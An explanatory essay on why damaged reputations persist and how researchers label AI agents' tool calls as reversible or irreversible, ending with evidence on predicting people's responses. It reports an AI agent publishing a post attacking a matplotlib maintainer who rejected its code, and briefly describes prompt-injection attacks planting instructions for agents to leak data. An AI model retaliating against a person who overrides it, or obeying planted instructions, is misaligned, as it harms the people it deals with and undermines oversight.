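Legal permanence also differs from the permanence of an action's effects. The court let Gimbel withdraw its linoleum offer, which left the contractor to find the linoleum elsewhere at a higher price. The opposite ruling would have shifted the cost of the mistake to Gimbel without eliminating it.

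An agent making an offer can sometimes set the rule for withdrawing it. The court in Drennan's case said it would have respected a clear statement that Star Paving could withdraw its bid at any time before acceptance. With such a statement, Star Paving could have corrected its price the next morning without owing Drennan anything for relying on the original bid, though Drennan might have chosen a slightly more expensive firm whose price he could count on.

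## Damage to reputation and why it can last

A firm's *reputation* is what other people believe about how it will behave. Even if a court makes a firm pay for breaking a contract, it can't make customers trust the firm again. To repair its reputation, the firm needs people to see it behave well, but they may no longer be following what it does.

### One failed delivery

Suppose a restaurant owner orders fish from a new supplier. Reliable suppliers fail to deliver 1% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time. The owner is 90% sure that this supplier is reliable, and then one morning the fish doesn't arrive.

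Out of 1,000 such suppliers, 900 would be reliable, and 9 of those would fail on a given morning. Of the 100 unreliable ones, 30 would fail. Only 9 of the 39 failing suppliers are reliable, so the owner's confidence that the supplier is reliable should drop from 90% to about 23%.

A successful delivery is much weaker evidence than a failed one, because even unreliable suppliers deliver 70% of the time. A failure divides the odds that the supplier is reliable by 30, while a success multiplies them by only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41. After one failure, the supplier needs ten successes in a row to bring the probability that it is reliable back to 90%.

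The supplier gets the chance only if the owner keeps ordering from it. Suppose she can also buy from a wholesaler known to fail 10% of the time. She does better with the original supplier only if she is at least 69% sure it is reliable. She is only 23% sure, so she switches, and her belief stays at 23% because she no longer sees whether the supplier delivers. If a contract had obliged her to keep ordering, six successful deliveries would have raised her belief to 71%, and she would have stayed by choice.

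The damage therefore lasts only if she stops ordering, which depends partly on when the failure happens. A failure after six successful deliveries would still leave her 71% sure that the supplier is reliable, so she would not switch. But about 6% of reliable suppliers fail at least once in their first six orders, and they lose her permanently through bad luck.

### Why bad impressions outlast good ones

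Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, used this mechanism to explain how people judge each other. People tend to keep meeting those they like and avoid those they don't. They will probably discover their mistake if they think too highly of a new acquaintance, but may never do so if their opinion is too low. Bad first impressions are more likely to change when people meet often whether or not they like each other, as colleagues or neighbours do.

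The effect doesn't require complete avoidance. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a person twice tries something whose true average value is zero. If the average of those two tries is positive, the person tries it ten more times. If it is negative, the person tries it only once more. The first two tries therefore make up one-sixth of the evidence after a good start and two-thirds after a bad one. As a result, about 59% of people end up with a negative average, even though they average their experiences correctly.

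A more careful learner would give less weight to a small sample. Denrell showed that this removes the error on average across learners, but when values and experiences follow bell curves, most learners still estimate too low. The errors average out because a smaller number of learners, who had good early experiences, estimate too high.

*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave this way when choosing between two bags of coloured balls. The bags had identical contents, but the researchers arranged the first 16 draws so that participants tended to believe the bags differed. Participants then made 84 draws of their own. When one ball in four cost them points, they still believed at the end that the bags differed by 7 percentage points. When three balls in four earned them points, the difference they believed in at the end was 4 percentage points,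 which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that false beliefs last longer when people are trying to avoid losses. That may be right, but the difference between 7 and 4 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Participants also chose the bag they thought was worse about 40% of the time, so they kept collecting plenty of evidence about it, unlike a restaurant owner who has switched suppliers and no longer gets any evidence about the old one.

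### Sellers with a first bad rating

Buyers on eBay rate sellers in public, so a buyer who has never dealt with a seller can still learn from those who have. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of individual sellers and found that weekly sales grew by 5% on average before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would fall to about 43 after the negative rating, instead of growing to about 163 without it.

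Later negative ratings had much less effect than the first. This roughly matches the fish supplier example, in which a first failure lowers the owner's belief by 67 percentage points and a second failure immediately afterwards lowers it by only 22.

The later ratings also arrived 25% faster. Buyers may have become quicker to complain about a seller who already had a bad rating, but the service may also have got worse. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. Someone who has decided to quit has little reason to pack parcels carefully, so buyers' reactions to a bad rating may not explain all of the decline in sales that follows it.

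A seller whose sales are shrinking by 8% a week still has customers, and everyone else can see the good ratings those customers leave. Public ratings therefore give a reliable seller a better chance of recovering than the fish supplier has with one restaurant. They help much less if the first bad rating drives nearly everyone away, or if the seller gives up.

### Broken promises and lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied what happens when people keep seeing the other side's behaviour. Each of their 262 participants played seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had decided in advance that the partner would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

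Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received handwritten notes falsely promising that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some received an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, or both.

Among participants who received no notes, trust mostly recovered as the partner kept returning $9. When the partner had lied and offered no later apology or promise, participants were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round. The partner had taken all the money in both groups, so the lie was the only difference between them.

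The new promise made trust recover faster but didn't change the level it finally reached. It raised the share of participants passing money in the third round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, and by only about 7 if the partner had. The apology had no significant effect. It included no offer to pay anything back and no explanation of the behaviour, so a fuller apology might have had more effect.

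One explanation for the lasting effect of lies is that a liar may behave well for a while in order to cheat again later, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence of honesty. In the fish supplier's case, if unreliable suppliers delivered 95% of the time instead of 70% while they knew a customer was watching, a supplier would need 83 successes in a row, rather than ten, to make up for one failure.

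The experiment also made trust unusually likely to recover. Participants learned after every round how much the partner would have returned, even if they had kept the $6. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recovery, and that people who end a relationship outside the laboratory will see less of the other side's later behaviour. Their results show that people can regain trust when they see evidence of trustworthy behaviour, but do not show how often people see such evidence outside the laboratory.

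### Apologies from machines

Much of the evidence on trust in machines after an error comes from studies of robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on tasks like those on a construction site. They rated their trust in it after a success, after a planned failure, and after an apology. The apology largely restored trust in how the robot communicated, but only partly restored trust in its competence and only modestly restored trust in its ability to make decisions.

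Optimistic participants treated a single error by the robot as normal and hardly cared whether it apologised, while pessimists wanted to see it correct the mistake. Two errors made people less willing to give it work again.

Other attempts to repair trust have had mixed results. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot made several mistakes and tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None fully restored trust, though the robot may have made its next mistake before people had time to recover from the last one.

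Another problem with apologizing for a software agent's mistake is that the user may not know whether the system has changed. If the developer has replaced the faulty model, its past failures are poor evidence about the new one. But users who left after the failure won't discover the improvement by using it, and those who stayed may have trouble telling whether the fault was fixed or just hasn't recurred by chance.

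### When backing down is the damage

In these cases, doing the opposite of the harmful action helps to repair the reputation if anyone sees it, but withdrawing a threat can itself damage a reputation. Suppose the fish supplier announces that it will stop serving restaurants that pay late, then backs down when a large customer refuses to pay on time. Deliveries continue, but every restaurant has now learned that the supplier doesn't carry out its threats.

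James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) bases a theory of international crises on this idea. In his model, each of two governments can attack, back down, or let the dispute escalate. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down suffers an *audience cost*, such as lost support at home, which is greater the longer the crisis has lasted.

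The leader may want backing down to be hard. If a government could withdraw a threat without penalty, its opponent would have little reason to believe the threat, since a bluffing government could make it just as easily. Audience costs make threats more credible by making bluffing riskier.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz used a survey experiment in the United States to test whether such costs exist. Respondents read about one country invading another. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing than of one who had stayed out from the start.

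Later experiments suggest that backing down causes less disapproval than that comparison implies, or that the disapproval is easier to avoid. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that people were more forgiving when the president said that new information had justified the change. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people disapproved of the threat itself. A president who carries out the threat faces that disapproval too, so backing down doesn't cause it.

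All of these experiments asked people to judge imaginary presidents, so they don't show whether a real president would lose an election. They do support the modest conclusion that someone who withdraws a threat because the facts have changed can give a reason that others may accept, while someone who gives in to pressure has shown that pressure works.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the agent's code change request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

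The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). According to the extracts in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post named him, accused him of "gatekeeping", and said he had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome.

The agent later published an apology, but by then other people had begun to retell the story. The technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written, then withdrew it. In a follow-up post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI systems, Shambaugh said he had wondered the day before what another agent searching the internet would make of the attack. Now an AI appeared to have invented quotations from him. The agent could not have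 corrected that article by apologizing or deleting its post.

The damage to Shambaugh's reputation was probably small, and many people came to admire him, though he had to spend time defending himself over a routine decision. Months of attention followed, and Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance mathematicians, called him a hero in the headline *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. He had a blog, a clear account of what had happened, and a story that journalists wanted to tell. Somebody without those advantages might have fared much worse. An employer who found only the attack and quietly rejected the person's job application would never hear the other side, just as the restaurant owner never sees the later deliveries.

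The agent's operator risked much less. According to a later post by Shambaugh, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment, but did not explain why it kept running for six days after the attack. Future employers and collaborators can't hold the episode against someone they can't identify, and the operator could also abandon the MJ Rathbun account and open another. In the fish market, a supplier could do the same by changing its name after a failure, which would take it from 23% back to 90%. If suppliers did this often, restaurants would trust all new suppliers less.

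Some of the damage may fall on other AI agents in the same way. Maintainers usually don't know who runs an agent that offers them code, so they have to rely on what they believe about agents in general. One blog post is weak evidence about thousands of other agents, and weaker still if a person directed it. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent, noting that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

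But even a weak reason can have a lasting effect if projects respond by refusing all code from agents, because they then won't see the useful contributions that might change their minds. Denrell's 2005 paper used the same mechanism to explain why people think too badly of groups they seldom meet. Matplotlib had reserved its task for humans before the attack, but the attack may have made other projects more willing to copy that restriction. The operator of a careful agent could then lose access to those projects because of what somebody else's agent wrote, and would have nothing to withdraw or apologise for.

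## How AI agents' actions are labelled today

An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests for other software to do something, such as edit a file or send an email. Researchers have proposed several ways to label a tool call before it runs, and these methods give different labels even to the same email.

Suppose a furniture shop's agent emails a customer that her sofa will arrive on Tuesday, when it will arrive on Thursday. The email is compensable under the definitions in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), because the agent can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) calls sending an email irreversible, because the software that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any message that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders in the highest of its five classes, the one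 for irreversible actions.

### What would make each label correct

The email is compensable only if the customer reads the correction before the mistake does her any real harm. The new date solves the problem if she reads it before asking for Tuesday off work, but it doesn't restore her lost pay if she has already taken a day's unpaid leave. In planning terms, the correction is a weak reversal, which works only if other people cooperate.

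The label also depends on whose losses count. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if a later action can leave the world in a state acceptable under the user's latest instructions. Here the user is the shop, so the customer's lost pay counts only if the shop's instructions cover it.

Under Metere's definition, an action is reversible only if the software can restore the affected object to its earlier state from a saved copy without anyone else's help. Sending an email never meets that condition, so Metere's label is correct whatever the customer does. An email that a spam filter hides from the customer gets the same label as one that costs her a day's pay.

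Waghmare and Sufi treat a delivered message as if the customer had read it and would remember it. They point out that people may still know what a deleted message said. That is true of people who read the message before it was deleted, but the label is too strict for a message that nobody has opened.

The labels also lead to different treatment. Zhai and colleagues let the agent send the email and correct it later if necessary. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should never take an action in their highest class on its own.

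Metere's design handles irreversible calls according to the *skill* the agent is using, which is a package of instructions and scripts it has loaded. If nobody has checked the skill, the software asks a person before every irreversible call. If an authorised signer has vouched for the skill and its list of permissions includes the call, the software approves the call automatically and records it. An approved email skill could therefore send a customer the wrong delivery date without anyone checking the email first, and the signer cannot vouch for how the customer will respond.

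Metere's "reversible" label is more dependable. It applies to file changes that the software holds in memory until it saves or discards them, so nobody else can have acted on a change before it is saved.

### Corrections with no readers

Zhai and colleagues tested their approach on users who change their minds while an agent is working. The agent had to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report, each in 12 to 15 steps. As soon as it took its first compensable or irreversible action, it received a new instruction that contradicted that action. In one run, the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead.

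One method finds the earliest action that conflicts with a new instruction, compensates for it, and keeps the work done before it. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting.

The result is good evidence that the method saves effort, but it doesn't show that corrections work on people. The tools were simulated, so no guest could have turned down another invitation because of the dinner. Another language model scored the run by reading the agent's emails, bookings and payments. The new instruction also arrived immediately, when real recipients would have had the least time to respond. A separate simulation delayed the instruction, but it counted only the agent's own discarded steps and corrections.

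Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instruction, no algorithm can avoid the burden of compensating for it. Some work is unavoidable by definition, since somebody has to write and send the correction. But the size of the burden can depend on the algorithm, since a quicker correction will usually save the furniture customer more trouble.

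Current labels for AI agents' actions class invitations and reminders as compensable, while publishing and paying are classed as irreversible. This may be because the sender of an invitation knows whom to send a correction to. But a wrong invitation sent to 500 people could do more lasting damage than a published report that three people read.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi's five classes come with a suggested policy for each:

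| Class | Meaning | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | no effect on anything outside the agent | act |
| R1 | exact restoration is possible | act, then tell the user |
| R2 | a further step can compensate at a limited, knowable cost | ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
| R4 | irreversible | never act alone |

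The earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is acting can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third condition is stricter than Zhai and colleagues' definition. Under their definition, an agent that creates a file can exactly reverse that action by deleting the file, even if somebody has read it in the meantime. The third condition is also the only one of the three that an agent can't check before acting, because it concerns what other people do afterwards.

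Waghmare and Sufi's convention is to label a call R4 if its purpose is to deliver something to outsiders. If a call changes something and sends a notification as a side effect, they ignore the notification and consider only whether the agent can reverse the change.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent moves a delivery in the shop's calendar, which automatically emails the customer the new date. If the agent can move the delivery back, the convention allows this to count as R1. If the agent instead writes to the customer directly with the same date, the message is R4. The customer learns the same thing either way and might take the same day off work. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

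### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 in category R0. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and 31 exactly restorable. Each tool starts with a label for the broadest thing it can do, and rules can lower the label for particular inputs, such as a database command that only reads.

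MCP already lets developers describe their tools as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that the tool deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these descriptions into their own classes, treating any open-world tool that isn't read-only as R4. The result differed from their own label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, partly because the descriptions can't express compensation, so the translation never produces R2.

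Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, also reviewed 150 of its labels and produced 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi was the only reviewer, and explained the first nine ratings but approved the other 139 in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The match rate therefore doesn't show how often two people would independently agree.

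Most of the mismatches were in the middle of the scale. Sufi kept 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends, R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 rated labels in between. Of the 31 tools originally labelled R1, one stayed there, 25 moved to R2 or R3, and five moved to R4. Waghmare and Sufi say that the differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Labels in the middle classes depend on the answers to those questions.

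The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers the overall match rate. If the sampled tools in each class were typical of that class, about 74% of all 536 labels would match. This estimate is more encouraging, but it relies on the same assisted review.

### When the labels trigger a request

Sorting actions into five classes could spare people some approval requests if many changes turned out to be safe. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, asking before every change would have produced 1,895 requests. Their system would have produced 1,904, or about 1.6 per run.

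The five classes therefore did not reduce the number of requests overall. In the version Waghmare and Sufi tested, the software asks before any R2, R3 or R4 action, so only R1 actions could have reduced the number, and few changes meet all three conditions for R1. Even when they simulated saving a private copy of a file before each suitable edit, this removed only one request from the runs without an attack.

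The system did better on the runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while the simple rule would have asked before 18. The system would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. An agent that has read private information can put it in the address it requests, and a label that covers only what a tool changes would miss this kind of disclosure.

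### Undoing somebody else's work

Other people can also respond to a change by building on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that a second person had edited after the agent. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the second person's work every time. Merging the two versions removed only the agent's edit if the second person had changed a different paragraph, but left the file unchanged if both had changed the same line.

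They found a worse problem in Git, a program that records successive versions of software. Their list labels saving a new version as R1 because a standard command can undo the latest one. But when another contributor had saved a version after the agent's, the command removed that contributor's version from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place. The contributor's file was still on disk.

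In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added later. Comparing the database with its state before the agent acted would have shown a perfect restoration, even though that person had lost data.

A program can guard against this by checking for later changes before it restores anything. Waghmare and Sufi's guards made this check and left the later work intact, but the agent's mistake then remained until somebody else dealt with it.

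### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a way to undo a tool call before allowing it. It relies on a list, written by a person for each type of business, of how to undo what each tool does. The program works backwards through the proposed calls and looks up an undo step for each. It then gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

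- For an exact inverse, the score is the list writer's confidence in the entry.
- For an undo that works only under some condition, it is the same confidence if the condition currently holds, and otherwise zero.
- For compensation that leaves a loss, it is the confidence multiplied by one minus the loss.
- For a call that uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, it is zero.

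If the writer is 95% confident that rebooking compensates for a cancelled flight and estimates the loss at 10%, that step scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. The plan gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. A plan with steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.855 therefore passes, but adding one outgoing email would reduce its score to zero.

Scoring a plan by its weakest step makes sense when one failure would ruin the whole plan, but it doesn't add up small losses. A plan with ten steps that each score 0.855 passes just as a plan with one such step does, even if each step leaves the customer with another fee. The program totals the losses only when it chooses between plans that have already passed.

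The zero for outside effects covers outgoing messages, deliveries and even handing a customer over to a human. In simulated shops, the program often blocked returns and exchanges for this reason, although customers usually undo a purchase by returning it. Across all the tests, the program blocked 1,745 calls, 833 of them because of outside effects.

Kang and colleagues tried the program with six language models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The average task reward, a score for completing the customer's request correctly, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for the small model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, but fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for the larger gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks.

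Kang and colleagues stress that the reward doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented. Nobody judged whether the blocked calls would have hurt anyone, so the total may include both dangerous mistakes and refunds that customers wanted.

The airline gains may also have little to do with the search. In one test, the researchers let the program use only exact inverses. The airline list had none, so the program blocked nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that searching for a way to undo a change worked better than blocking it.

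The results also depend on the 0.80 threshold. Of the airline decisions for which the program found at least one possible undo plan, 37% passed at 0.80. At 0.85, 18% would have passed, and at 0.50, all would have. The scores come from a person's estimates of confidence and loss, so small changes in those estimates could decide whether the agent can change a booking.

### How often agents do something irreversible

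Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, based on a random sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Claude judged each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand, though they compared Claude's judgements with internal data where they could. Claude also could not distinguish real calls from tests, and had no information about what any recipient did next. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many calls looked irreversible when the agent made them.

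The figure also depends on whether emails count as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so it would probably be lower under Zhai and colleagues' definition.

Many jobs can include an irreversible action even when only a small share of calls are irreversible. If an agent makes 124 calls to research and draft a reply and then one call to send it, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job like this has an irreversible outcome. Anthropic couldn't group the calls into jobs, so its data don't show how many jobs include an irreversible action. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents read and edit many files before anyone outside sees the result. This may also explain why Anthropic's figure is so far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible.

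Anthropic recommends that governments not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that people need to be able to monitor agents and intervene effectively, and it advises developers to train models to ask when they are uncertain. Its evidence comes mainly from its programming agent, Claude Code, whose experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

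Relying on interrupting an agent is reasonable for code, because a programmer can usually still reverse a bad edit. But if a shop manager interrupts an agent a minute after it has emailed a customer, this can only prevent the next email, because the first has already arrived.

### Rules in place of predictions

None of the four labelling schemes predicts how a particular recipient will respond. Suppose the furniture shop sends the wrong date to two customers, one who works from home and one who must take unpaid leave to receive a delivery. Each scheme gives both emails the same label, even if the agent has this information about the customers. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower some labels for a documented reason, but not the label on a disclosure.

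Some of the rules contain a prediction that a person made in advance. Someone who writes an airline list and puts the loss from rebooking at 10% is guessing how airlines usually treat such requests, and the program applies that guess to every booking. Zhai and colleagues' label for invitations similarly depends on a general expectation that corrections will be good enough.

Claude's judgements for Anthropic are different because Claude reads the conversation. If the second customer had mentioned her unpaid leave, Claude could have taken it into account. But Anthropic used these judgements to count calls after agents had made them, not to decide which calls to allow.

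A fixed rule applies regardless of the agent's own judgment. If every email to an outsider needs approval, an agent can't skip the request because it thinks the customer won't mind. But the rule also treats a note about parking the same way as a false tip to the police.

The published results can't show which rule suits an ordinary email best, because none of these researchers recorded what recipients did. Metere's software logs the request, the decision and whether the email went out. Kang and colleagues' logs show which calls the program blocked, but not which would have caused harm. To find out whether its delivery emails are compensable, the furniture shop would have to ask its customers what they had done before the correction arrived.

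## How accurately other people's responses can be predicted

If the furniture shop asked its customers what they had done about a wrong delivery date, it would learn how people responded to emails it had already sent. To label the next email beforehand, the shop's agent would have to predict a response that hasn't happened yet. One argument holds that no agent can do this well enough:

1. The right label for a response-dependent action depends on how other people will respond.
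2. To label such actions reliably in advance, an agent must therefore be able to predict the responses reliably.
3. No agent can predict the responses that reliably.
4. So no agent can reliably label response-dependent actions in advance.

The first step follows from the definition of a response-dependent action. The second is questionable, because a cautious enough rule might give safe labels without predicting anything. The third is about how predictable people are, and whether it is true depends on what the agent needs to predict.

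Suppose a shop's agent is about to email 500 customers a delivery date that might still change. It could try to predict how many of them will take a day off work, whether one particular customer will, or whether anyone will respond in a rare way with large consequences, such as posting a complaint that thousands of people share. The shop needs only the first prediction to decide how much money to set aside for compensation. But whether an email does lasting damage often depends on one customer's situation or on the rare response.

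### What people do on average

Language models now predict the average results of many experiments on people fairly well. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answer each version of a survey as various Americans might, then compared its answers across versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

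GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects. An agent with the same tendency would overestimate how many customers would act on a wrong date, which would make it more cautious. But it would also overestimate how well a correction would work.

Newer models' forecasts can come close to the actual size of an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to forecast results that came out after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations over 862 forecasts. If 20% of people would take an action without the intervention, that is an error of about two percentage points in the predicted change in that share.

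Astra's average squared error was about half that of a forecaster who always predicted no effect, even though such a forecaster would often have been close because many of the real effects were small. Each model also gave a range that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 75% and 83% of the time, so these five were fairly good at judging how uncertain their forecasts were.

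These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. A few studies produced much of the error, so predictions that typically miss by two points can occasionally miss by much more.

Models have had more trouble when an effect depends on people's circumstances. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The furniture shop would face an interaction if only customers without paid leave lost money because of a wrong date. Newer models may do better.

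The claim that no agent can predict other people's responses well enough is therefore too strong for average responses in familiar, well-described situations. An agent could reasonably use forecasts of these averages to choose between two wordings of an email, or to estimate how many customers will need compensation.

### What one person does

A forecast can be right about a group but wrong about its members. If the agent predicts that 50 of the 500 customers will take a day off, and 50 do, its forecast for the group is exactly right even if it picked the wrong 50. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a milder case, in which giving a large Qwen model fuller profiles of the people in one test improved its forecast for the group but made it less accurate about individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026)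 found that a Llama model could reproduce how much groups cooperated in a game, but not the variety of strategies individuals used.

Researchers have tried to predict individuals' responses by building *digital twins*, language models that use what a person has told them to answer questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building them, in which over 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' accuracy on other questions was about 0.72, or 88% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers.

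Those figures imply that people scored only about 0.82 at predicting themselves. Even a twin with a perfect record of someone's past answers would therefore make some errors, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They ran 19 new studies with people from the dataset and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Converted to a seven-point scale, the average errors were:

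| What the model knew about the person | Average error in points | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 2.2 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy beyond facts such as age, income and political party. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another, but only to 0.20. At that level, the twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

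Suppose that 50 of the furniture shop's 500 customers would lose a day's pay over a wrong date, and that the agent's predictions of who they are have a correlation of 0.20 with the truth. If the agent phoned the 50 customers who seemed most at risk, it would reach about nine of those who really were, assuming that risk follows a bell curve, compared with five if it chose at random.

Another well-known project did better on its own measure. Its researchers built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched the participants' answers to a general survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. The project also reported a correlation much higher than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that it compared answers across questions for each person, not across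 people for each question. A model can do well on that comparison by knowing which questions nearly everyone answers alike, without predicting how people differ, which is what the shop needs to know about its customers.

Another approach is to train a model on human behaviour, as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) did with Centaur, a Llama model further trained on records of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's decisions in such experiments remarkably well, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which disputes that this makes it a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not it came from people. An agent that only has to label an email doesn't need a theory of the mind, as long as the email resembles the experiments Centaur was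 trained on.

More personal information doesn't reliably improve these predictions either. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on a larger collection of experiments and found that telling a model about a particular participant did not improve its predictions for that person. It also found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes its behaviour less like people's. This is a problem for an agent that uses the same assistant model to write emails to customers and predict their reactions.

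Current evidence supports the claim that individual responses are hard to predict. Much of the difficulty may come from missing data that could be collected. The shop could learn little about whether a customer has paid leave from her answers to five hundred questions about personality and economic preferences, but it could find out by asking her when she orders the sofa.

### Responses that spread

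A complaint becomes a large problem only if other people pass it on, and they are more likely to do so if many others already have. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied how this affects predictability by running the same process several times. Across two experiments, 14,341 people, most recruited through a website for teenagers, listened to 48 unknown songs and could download the ones they liked.

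Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate groups, whose members could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group began with the same songs and no downloads.

The same song could succeed in one group and do poorly in another. Its share of downloads varied more between groups that saw the download counts than between groups that chose without seeing them. The differences grew in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and those they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

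This unpredictability came from chance. Every group had the same songs and the groups were indistinguishable, so Salganik and colleagues concluded that learning more about the songs or the groups could not have eliminated it. Outside an experiment, people see only one of the possible histories, so the winning song can look as if it was always going to win.

In a simple model of the effect, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so even someone who knows the rule can't predict which song will lead. But if seven of the first ten listeners pick the first song, the chance that it ends up ahead rises from 50% to about 89%. Early responses make prediction much easier, but they are available only after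 the action has happened.

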